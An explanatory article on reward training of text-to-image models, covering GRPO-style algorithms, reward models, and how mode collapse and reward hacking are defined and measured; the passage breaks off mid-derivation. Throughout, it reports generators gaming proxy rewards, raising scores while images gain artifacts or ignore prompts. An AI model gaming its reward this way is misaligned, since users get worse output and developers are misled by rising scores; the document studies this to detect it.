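# Mode collapse and reward hacking in online reinforcement learning of text-to-image models

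## How a text-to-image model is trained on a reward

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, so that its output resembles that collection. But users mostly want good-looking pictures that show what the prompt asked for, so many developers add a second phase. In this phase, the model generates images, a scoring function rates them, and training updates the model's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called online reinforcement learning. It is "online" because the current version of the model generates the images that are scored.

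The score is a proxy reward, a number a computer can calculate that stands in for what people want from an image. Training against it for too long leads to mode collapse and reward hacking. In mode collapse, the model loses variety and returns nearly the same image every time for a given prompt. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the image quality it stands for falls. The two often occur together, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes both to the proxy capturing only part of the goal.

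### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real image and have the network predict that noise. After enough repetitions, the network can estimate the noise in any half-finished image. At each generation step, the network uses the prompt and the current noisy image to estimate the noise, and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps. Models such as Stable Diffusion do all of this on a compressed representation of the image (the latent), which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

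A flow model does much the same thing with a different bookkeeping. Write $x_0$ for a clean image and $z$ for pure noise. The points between them lie on a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,z,$$

with $t=0$ at the image and $t=1$ at the noise. The network learns the velocity $v = z - x_0$, the direction from image to noise, and the sampler follows it backwards. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, call diffusion and flow models "two sides of a coin": after a change of variables, one step of either is the current latent plus the network's output times the change in noise level. One difference matters a great deal for reward training, though. The standard flow sampler adds no randomness along the way, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture completely.

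An autoregressive image model works more like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list of visual building blocks, and generates them one at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every entry on the list, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the sampler draws one. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels.

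### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reward training requires calculating how the probability of a particular image changes when the weights change. This is easy for an autoregressive model, since the probability of the sequence is the product of the token probabilities. But a diffusion model can reach the same finished image through countless different paths through the noise, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them that nobody can compute exactly.

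Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by treating every denoising step as a decision. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy latent $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the generator itself, seen as a rule $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ that gives a probability to each possible next latent. ($\theta$ stands for the model's weights.)
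- The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ on the finished image and zero at every step before that.

The usual diffusion sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution. The network computes its mean, and a schedule fixes its variance in advance. The log-probability of a single step therefore has an exact formula, and the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

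The method generates a picture, stores every sampling step, and then makes those steps more probable in proportion to how well the picture scored. Since the variance is fixed, training can make a step more probable only by shifting the predicted mean toward the latent that the sampler drew. The formula never differentiates the reward, so any score will work, including the output of a program that counts objects.

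The drawback is crude credit assignment, because a single number scores the whole path. The group-based methods described below have the same problem. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the learning signal for an image is the same at every step, so if the final image is good, training reinforces a step that damaged the composition as much as one that repaired it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the difficulties of adapting such methods from text to images.

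An autoregressive model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the reward again comes only at the end. Here, however, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it sets the spread of each step as well as its centre.

### Giving a flow model something to decide

The scheme above is hard to apply to a deterministic sampler, which makes no decisions as it generates an image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names two obstacles. The first is that the step probabilities needed for the update take a lot of computation. The second, more serious obstacle is the lack of exploration. Reinforcement learning works by trying different actions and comparing the results, but the only variation in a flow model comes from the starting noise.

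Their solution replaces the sampler's ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t = v_t\,dt$, with a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that injects fresh noise and still has the same distribution of latents at every noise level. With $t$ running down from 1 to 0 in steps of size $h$, one step is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

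The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary flow step. Substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$ into $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ gives $z$, so this expression is the model's estimate of the noise in the current latent. The second term removes a little extra noise, and the last term adds random noise back. In theory the two balance, and the overall distribution of images stays the same. Liu and colleagues found 40-step samples from the two samplers visually indistinguishable. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with fixed variance $\sigma_t^2 h$, so policy-gradient methods apply.

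The parameter $a$ sets the amount of noise, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. In a test with text rendering as the reward, the model explored too little at $a=0.1$ and the reward rose slowly. The reward rose faster at $a=0.7$, but raising $a$ to 1.0 gave no further improvement. At much higher values, the images degraded severely, every reward was zero and training failed. Xue and colleagues derived a similar conversion that also covers diffusion models. They evaluate the trained model with the deterministic sampler, so they add noise only during training.

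### One GRPO update

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for training language models. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) often train a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as a baseline for judging each result. GRPO does without this network by generating a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

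Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a white wall", the group has four images, and the reward gives them the made-up scores 8, 5, 4 and 3. The advantage of image $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A^i = \frac{r^i-\operatorname{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\operatorname{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}.$$

The mean here is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.87.

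| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +3 | +1.60 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | −1.07 |

The update makes the steps that led to image 1 more probable and those that led to images 3 and 4 less probable. Image 2 has no effect. Because each score is judged relative to the group, the steps that led to the least bad of four bad pictures still become more probable. The division also means that scores of 5.03, 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98 give exactly the same four advantages as 8, 5, 4 and 3. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "illusory advantage" and considers it a root cause of reward hacking, because a learned reward often gives similar images almost identical scores.

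Next comes the probability ratio. Training can take several gradient steps on one batch of images, during which the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. For each denoising step the algorithm computes

$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)},$$

which is 1 at the start and grows as the update makes that step more probable. The quantity to maximise is the ratio times the advantage, with a limit on how much a single batch can achieve. Take a clipping range of $\epsilon=0.2$. For image 1, pushing the ratio above 1.2 earns nothing further. For image 4, nothing is gained by pushing it below 0.8. Averaged over images and steps, and with a penalty at the end, the full objective is

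$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^iA^i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reward training. Clipping limits how far the model moves within one round, whereas the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model. Because both policies take normally distributed steps with the same variance, the divergence at a step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2h$. Ideally the penalty would use the divergence between the distributions of finished images, but computing that involves the same intractable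 sum as before. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) proved in *DPOK* that the per-step divergences add up to an upper bound on it. The coefficient $\beta$ is small. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for object composition and text rendering and 0.01 for a human-preference reward. Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out by default.

The loop then repeats with new images from the updated model. Liu and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images. They generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 used at test time, which made training more than four times faster with no loss in final reward. The 10-step images have visible colour drift and blur, but the algorithm needs only a useful ranking within each group.

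Implementations also differ in where the group's variety comes from. Xue and colleagues start every image in a group from the same noise because they found that different starting noise led to reward hacking when they trained video models. The generic recipe in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws new starting noise for each image and has no KL term.

### What the common rewards measure

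Most learned rewards for images build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a common space where matching pairs lie close together. The simplest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores an image without using the prompt. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork.

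PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked the better one. They then fine-tuned a version of CLIP on about 584,000 of these comparisons to give the preferred image in each pair the higher score. On held-out pairs, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, the best result among these rewards. Human experts agreed with the user 68.0% of the time, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind. The aesthetic predictor, a popular reward, scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing under the paper's scoring rule for ties.

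The Human Preference Score (HPS) is trained on the choices of paid annotators. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected 798,090 choices between images from nine generators plus real photographs. ChatGPT was first used to remove style words, such as artists' names, from user-written prompts. The paper fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 of the choices, which cover only four of the generators and the photographs, and kept the rest for testing. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a larger vision-language model and collected 1.17 million comparisons, partly because earlier preference models had learned mostly from the output of older diffusion models. ImageReward, another preference model, uses a different image-text network, BLIP, and a smaller dataset of 137,000 expert comparisons over about 9,000 prompts.

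Rule-based rewards check one thing each. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts about objects, and its scoring program runs an object detector on the image. For counting, Liu and colleagues turn its result into the reward

$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For colour and position, the right number of objects earns part of the reward and the right colour or place earns the rest. The text-recognition reward (often labelled OCR, for optical character recognition) reads the lettering in the image and counts the single-character edits $N_e$ that would turn it into the requested text, giving $r=\max(1-N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of that text. "OPFN" on a sign that should read "OPEN" also scores 0.75.

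He and colleagues regard both learned preference models and rule-based checks as imperfect. A learned preference model is reliable only for images like those it was trained on, and online training can lead the generator to produce very different images. A rule-based check is more objective, but one that scores only lettering will give the top score to a blurry, ugly image of a storefront if the lettering is perfect.

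### From DDPO to GRPO

By the end of 2023, researchers had tried three ways of using a reward. The earliest was to generate images and then continue ordinary training on them, with more weight on those that scored well. Black and colleagues compared this with their policy-gradient method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and DDPO reached higher rewards on every task they tried. It also changed the style of the images. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, naturalistic animal pictures turned into artistic drawings. With a reward for matching the prompt, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues left over-optimisation to future work. Fan and colleagues independently developed DPOK the same year, with ImageReward as the reward and the KL penalty built in, though they mostly trained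 a separate model for each prompt.

Clark and colleagues took the third way with a method called DRaFT. If the reward is a neural network, its gradient gives the direction in which to change the image to increase the reward. DRaFT passes that gradient back through the sampling steps into the generator's weights. It maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, and passing the gradient through only the last step worked better than passing it through all 50. Images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring ones. DRaFT needs a differentiable reward, so it can't use GenEval's object counts in their usual form.

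Policy gradients regained attention in May 2025, when Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied GRPO to modern flow models. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% and its text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. DanceGRPO trained on more than 10,000 prompts, a scale at which it describes DDPO and DPOK as unstable. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO and 0.357 for ReFL, an earlier relative of DRaFT. The margin over ReFL is small, so the main advantage over methods that use the reward's gradient is a wider choice of rewards. Models trained on HPS alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures, and adding CLIP's measure of image-text match as a second reward helped keep them realistic.

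Researchers soon applied the same algorithm to autoregressive models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists SimpleAR, T2I-R1 and ReasonGen-R1 as early examples. The last two also train the model to reason in text about the picture. Adapting the algorithm from language models caused some problems. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) reports that the STAGE method had to address contradictory gradients and unstable entropy during GRPO training, because image tokens represent continuous visual content and need different handling from words.

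## How the two failures are defined, measured and told apart

Training on a proxy reward raises that reward, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of better pictures. To detect either failure, researchers need to define it and measure it with a metric that training did not target.

### When a proxy counts as hacked

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why reward hacking is hard to define precisely. A definition has to exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, even though maximising them makes things worse. It also needs a threshold, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one. An earlier proposal counted a proxy as unhackable only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, and almost no practical proxy does. Other work assumed that the two rewards never differ by more than some constant,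 but in many realistic cases the gap can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues solve both problems by comparing with a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy does. In one of their examples, traffic control, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation can break down once an algorithm optimises speed alone.

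For images, the natural base policy is the model before reward training, and He and colleagues adapt the definition in that form. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable with respect to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

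In words, some policy that maximizes the proxy does worse than the untrained model on what people want. This version omits the correlation condition, which probably matters little in practice because developers don't choose rewards unrelated to image quality.

The threshold separates hacking from over-optimisation. Suppose people would rate the reference model's images 6 out of 10 on average, and that during training the rating rises to 7 at step 500, then falls to 6.5 at step 1,000 and 5 at step 2,000. Over-optimisation starts at step 500, when the rating begins to fall, and hacking starts after step 1,000, when the rating drops below the reference model's 6.

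The strict definition involves a policy that maximises the proxy and a true reward, but real training runs don't reach such a policy and nobody can compute the true reward. Researchers instead check whether the trained model scores lower than the reference model on held-out rewards.

### Mode collapse and the dispute over names

Mode collapse is a property of a set of images, so a single picture can't reveal it. Given one prompt, such as a living room, a good model should vary the layout, lighting and furniture across a hundred images generated from different starting noise. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) shows that a model trained with Flow-GRPO instead produces similar-looking rooms, and similar-looking people for a portrait prompt. The images compared must all come from the same prompt, because a model that had memorised one picture per prompt would still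 produce varied images across different prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this reward hacking. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) use the term for the collapse itself, in which a model produces only "a very small subset of samples". They argue that reward hacking in this sense is inevitable without regularisation, however good the reward is. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking would be impossible with a perfect reward, because maximising the true reward can't lower it. The two papers define the term differently, so their claims don't contradict each other.

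*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) coins the term "preference mode collapse" for convergence on the narrow look that a preference reward favours, and classifies it as a specific form of reward hacking. It attributes the collapse to the reward model's biases, so a better reward should help. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual contrast between proxy and true goal, but the common symptom it reports is visual artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists over-optimisation and mode collapse as two problems.

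This is partly a matter of vocabulary, but it also depends on whether variety belongs to the true reward. People who ask for four images usually want four different ones, so a model that has lost its variety serves them worse, and Chen and colleagues' usage fits the informal idea of hacking well. In the formal definition, however, $J$ is an average of scores given to images one at a time, so a hundred copies of the best image have the highest possible average. Because scores for single images can't show that the images are copies, a formal test for hacking will miss collapse, and variety has to be measured separately.

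### Two checks on a trained model

Once the proxy reward has risen, the diagnosis depends on how the trained model compares with the reference model in two respects.

| | Variety within a prompt holds up | Variety within a prompt falls |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out quality holds up or rises | Real improvement | Mode collapse |
| Held-out quality falls | Reward hacking | Both failures |

A model that keeps producing the same excellent portrait belongs at the top right, while one that still varies its compositions but gives them all the same oily gloss belongs at the bottom left.

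Lee and colleagues report a case that probably belongs at the bottom right. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with DDPO, a 2023 policy-gradient method. The aesthetic score rose from 5.40 to 6.83. Diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.48, and ImageReward, which was not used in training, fell from 0.90 to 0.27. The standard deviation is 0.05 for the trained model's diversity score and 1.01 for its ImageReward, so the loss of variety is clear but the loss of quality is much less certain. Lee and colleagues took these numbers from the last checkpoint before what they regarded as over-optimisation, so a model can evidently lose much of its variety before that point.

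### Distances between pairs of images

The simplest diversity measures generate several images for a prompt, compute a distance for every pair and take the average. Comparing raw pixels would be useless, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of them. Researchers instead pass each image through a trained vision network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features or embeddings. He and colleagues use DINOv3, a network trained on images without human labels. With $e_i$ as the features of image $i$, their score is the average cosine distance,

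$$\text{Div}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}\right),$$

which is zero when all the features point in the same direction.

Lee and colleagues use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares a network's internal activations at matching positions in two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Comparing by position makes it sensitive to where things are in the frame. DreamSim, another common choice, combines features from several networks and is tuned on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. It is meant to capture layout and content as well as texture.

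The average distance between images rises more slowly as variety grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. If a large sample contains $k$ equally common and completely different kinds of image, the average distance is about $1-1/k$. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. The average also doesn't show how the variety is distributed. If a model produces two groups of 50 identical images, with nothing in common between the groups, the average distance is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a model that produces 100 different images, each half similar to every other, although only the first model has collapsed to two pictures.

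### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. They borrowed the idea from ecology, which measures a habitat's diversity as the exponential of the entropy of its species distribution. A habitat with eight equally common species scores 8, and a habitat dominated by a single species scores close to 1.

Images don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score works from similarities. For $n$ images, fill an $n\times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Divide the table by $n$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. These are never negative and always sum to one, so they can play the part of species shares:

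$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Here is the calculation for ten images, assuming that any two are either identical or completely different.

| Ten images | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nine of one kind, one of another | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Five of each kind | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| All different | ten of 0.1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

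The score also separates the two sets of 100 images that had the same average distance. The set made up of two groups of copies scores 2, and the set of half-similar images scores about 19.

That last figure depends on the sample size. Ten half-similar images would score only 5.3, so Vendi scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of images. They also depend on the features, and a score of 5 doesn't mean a person would find exactly five kinds of picture.

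Rare kinds add little to the score, as the second row shows. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a parameter to the formula, called the order, that controls how much they count. The nine-to-one set scores 1.90 at order 0.1, nearly as much as an even split, and 1.11 at infinite order. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, since low orders respond more to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. The choice of order could matter for mode collapse, because a model that still produces its old compositions one time in fifty has lost less than a model that never does, yet the two get nearly the same standard score, which uses order 1.

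Bad images can raise all of these measures, which is a serious flaw. Ten pictures broken in ten different ways lie far apart in feature space, and strong noise may have the same effect. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score together with a quality metric. When He and colleagues built diversity into a training signal, they faced the same problem. They apply the signal only to images that already scored above their group's average, so that the model can't gain by generating abnormal pictures.

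### Comparing the trained model with its base

Another approach is to measure how much of the base model's range of outputs remains after training. Jena and colleagues chose 40 complex prompts and generated 50 images for each, using the same random seeds for the base model and the trained one. They then compared the two sets of images with several measures.

The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes both collections through Inception, an older image classifier, fits a normal distribution to each set of features, and computes

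$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. Zero means that the two fitted distributions match. FID is usually computed against real photographs, but in this use the base model's images take their place.

Reward training is supposed to change the images. If it makes every picture sharper and better lit without reducing variety, the mean moves and FID gets worse. Suppose, in one dimension, that the base model's features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A has shifted to mean 2 and kept its full spread, while model B still has mean 0 but its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.2. In one dimension FID is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, so A's FID is 4 and B's is 0.64, which puts B much closer to the base model even though B is the one that collapsed.

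Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance, which ignores the means and compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices:

$$\text{SCD}=\sum_i\big(\lambda_1^{(i)}-\lambda_2^{(i)}\big)^2.$$

In the example, the eigenvalues are the variances. Model A gets 0 and model B gets $(1-0.04)^2=0.92$, which ranks them correctly. However, the spectral distance ignores rotations as well as shifts. If a model stopped varying people's poses and began varying the background colour by an equal amount, its score would stay perfect.

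They also report recall, the share of the base model's images that the trained model's output still covers. A base image counts as covered if it falls inside a sphere around at least one of the trained model's images, where each sphere extends to that image's tenth-nearest neighbour. Recall is easier to interpret than FID because it measures only coverage, but a change of style also lowers recall by moving the spheres away from the base images.

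### Held-out rewards and human ratings

Quality is harder to measure than variety because the obvious measures are the same kind of reward model that training exploits. Researchers usually train on one reward and test on others. He et al. trained on GenEval or text recognition and tested on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP's text-match score and HPSv3. If the training reward rises while the other scores fall, it is reasonable to diagnose reward hacking.

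The reverse inference is weaker. These models build on CLIP or on similar collections of human choices, so they may miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues tested this directly for artifacts. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair from the same prompt, in which people had judged that only one image had artifacts. They then recorded which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half.

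HPS was right 53% of the time and DeQA, a predictor of image quality, 51%, about the same as chance. ImageReward did best among the existing rewards at 68%. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, another quality predictor, did worse than chance, giving the clean image the higher score in only 42% and 39% of pairs. An object detector used as a reward for prompt-following reached 58%, but it gave tied scores to 143 of the pairs. With 202 pairs, random guessing could land several points above or below 50%, so small differences between these models mean little. Still, a model could fill its pictures with extra limbs and lose almost nothing on most of the standard held-out scores, so steady held-out scores are much weaker evidence than falling ones.

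Human ratings avoid this problem, although most studies are small and their design affects the result. Tan and colleagues had 20 volunteers compare sets of images from two trained models, plain Flow-GRPO and a version with their perceptual-entropy term, which is meant to preserve variety. The volunteers chose the second model as more diverse in 82% of the 100 judgements, so the loss of variety under Flow-GRPO is visible to people. Quality ratings were close, with 38% favouring the second model, 43% favouring Flow-GRPO and the rest showing no preference. The volunteers didn't compare either model with the untrained base model, however, so the study doesn't show whether Flow-GRPO improved the images.

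Chen and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best of five models, including the untrained base model. The votes allow a comparison with the base model, but each model's share also depends on the other four, so a model that is always a close second gets no votes.

### One base model, two rewards

Tan et al. and Chen et al. each trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow model from Black Forest Labs, with Flow-GRPO. One group used PickScore as the reward and the other used HPSv2.1. Each cell shows the base model's score, then the trained model's.

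| Score | Reward: PickScore (Tan and colleagues) | Reward: HPS-v2.1 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.226 → 0.243 (proxy) | 0.240 → 0.239 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.312 → 0.337 | 0.310 → 0.367 (proxy) |
| ImageReward | 1.089 → 1.375 | 1.670 → 1.703 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.837 → 6.305 | 6.417 → 5.888 |
| CLIP text match | 0.388 → 0.396 | 0.315 → 0.283 |
| Unified Reward | 3.540 → 3.738 | not reported |
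| Q-Align | not reported | 4.922 → 4.969 |
| DeQA | not reported | 4.456 → 4.432 |
| GenEval | not reported | 0.663 → 0.517 |

The untrained model is nominally the same in both columns, but its ImageReward is 1.089 in one and 1.670 in the other, presumably because the prompts, settings or scoring code differ. Only changes within a column are therefore meaningful.

With PickScore as the reward, PickScore and the five held-out quality scores all rose, but variety fell. Tan and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and measured their variety with the Vendi score. It fell from 5.14 to 2.82 with DINO features, from 2.61 to 1.69 with CLIP features, from 1.26 to 1.13 with ImageReward features and from 1.15 to 1.09 with PickScore features.

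Those last two drops are larger than they look, because the lowest possible Vendi score is 1. The score's distance above that minimum fell by 56% with DINO features, 57% with CLIP, 50% with ImageReward and 40% with PickScore. About half the variety therefore disappeared under four quite different feature spaces. This is the clearest available example of mode collapse without measurable reward hacking, although the scores used to measure reward hacking are poor at detecting artifacts and may have missed some.

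In the run on HPS, by contrast, the proxy rose by 18% while the GenEval score for objects fell by 22%. CLIP's text-match score and the aesthetic score also fell. PickScore and DeQA hardly moved, and ImageReward and Q-Align (another learned quality score) rose slightly. A researcher who had held out only ImageReward and Q-Align would have reported an improvement. The losses are mostly in following the prompt, which is enough to count as reward hacking if users care about getting what they asked for.

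Chen and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO for 300 steps with hyperparameters taken from a stable PickScore configuration. A configuration tuned for HPS might have done less damage, so the comparison doesn't establish that HPS is easier to hack than PickScore.

### DivGenBench and the variety a prompt asks for

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure how varied these models' images are. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four aspects of an image, and each aspect has its own score. The prompts state what variation the images should show. One typical prompt describes a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, and another describes a silver fire hydrant in the Rococo style.

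- **Identity.** The prompts combine ages, ethnicities, genders and 40 physical features. A face-recognition network, ArcFace, turns each generated face into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. Lower means more varied.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated image, the benchmark finds the most similar painting in a large set of real ones, using features that capture style. It counts how many different paintings come up, estimates how many would come up with unlimited images, and divides by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the model covers as much of the collection as real art does.
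- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five of some everyday object, and the model generates several images for each prompt. A detector draws a box around every object, and the benchmark matches the boxes between two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The score is one minus the average overlap.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of saturation, contrast and brightness. The score adds up the standard deviations of those three quantities across the images.

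Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, once on HPS alone and once on HPS combined with CLIP's text-match score.

| | Identity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
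| Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

With HPS alone, every score got worse for both methods, and Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage. The human votes were consistent with these scores. When asked which model best delivered the requested variety in tone, people chose base FLUX 27% of the time, DanceGRPO 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%. For style, they chose base FLUX 18% of the time and Flow-GRPO 9%.

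However, most of this is not mode collapse in the sense of lost variety within a prompt, because the identity, style and tone scores pool images from different prompts. They measure whether the model produces variety when the prompt asks for it. A model that memorised one perfect image per prompt could score well on all three, while one that ignored the words "Rococo" and "Cubism" would score badly on style even if its hundred fire hydrants were all different. The fall in style coverage from 0.179 to 0.044 could therefore be another symptom of poor prompt-following, like the drop in GenEval. Consistent with this, adding CLIP, which rewards matching the text, brought Flow-GRPO's style score back up to 0.133 and its GenEval score to 0.636, close to the original 0.663.

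Only the layout score compares images from the same prompt. It fell from 0.563 to 0.389 under Flow-GRPO, so some variety within prompts did disappear, at least in where the objects are placed. Inconsistent object counts can raise this score, because the overlap between two images is divided by the larger of their two counts. Suppose each of two images shows two boats, and the matched boxes overlap by 0.6 and 0.2. The similarity is $0.8/2=0.4$, which makes the layout score 0.6. If the second image wrongly contains a third boat, the similarity drops to $0.8/3\approx0.27$ and the score rises to 0.73. Chen and colleagues show examples in which both trained models draw the wrong number of objects. Such errors could only have made the measured loss of variety look smaller, so this run belongs in the table's bottom right cell, with both failures present.

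## Why maximising an average reward removes variety

When Tan and colleagues trained FLUX on PickScore, five held-out quality scores rose while variety fell by about half. Maximising an average reward can explain this combination, which a flawed reward can't easily explain.

### The best distribution is a single image

Suppose a model has only two pictures to offer for a prompt, one scoring 1.0 and the other 0.9. If it produces each half the time, the average reward is 0.95. Moving probability to the first picture raises the average, which keeps rising until the second picture never appears. With more pictures the logic is the same. For a distribution $p$ over images, the objective is

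$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x),$$

and a weighted average can equal the largest score only if all the weight sits on images that have that score.

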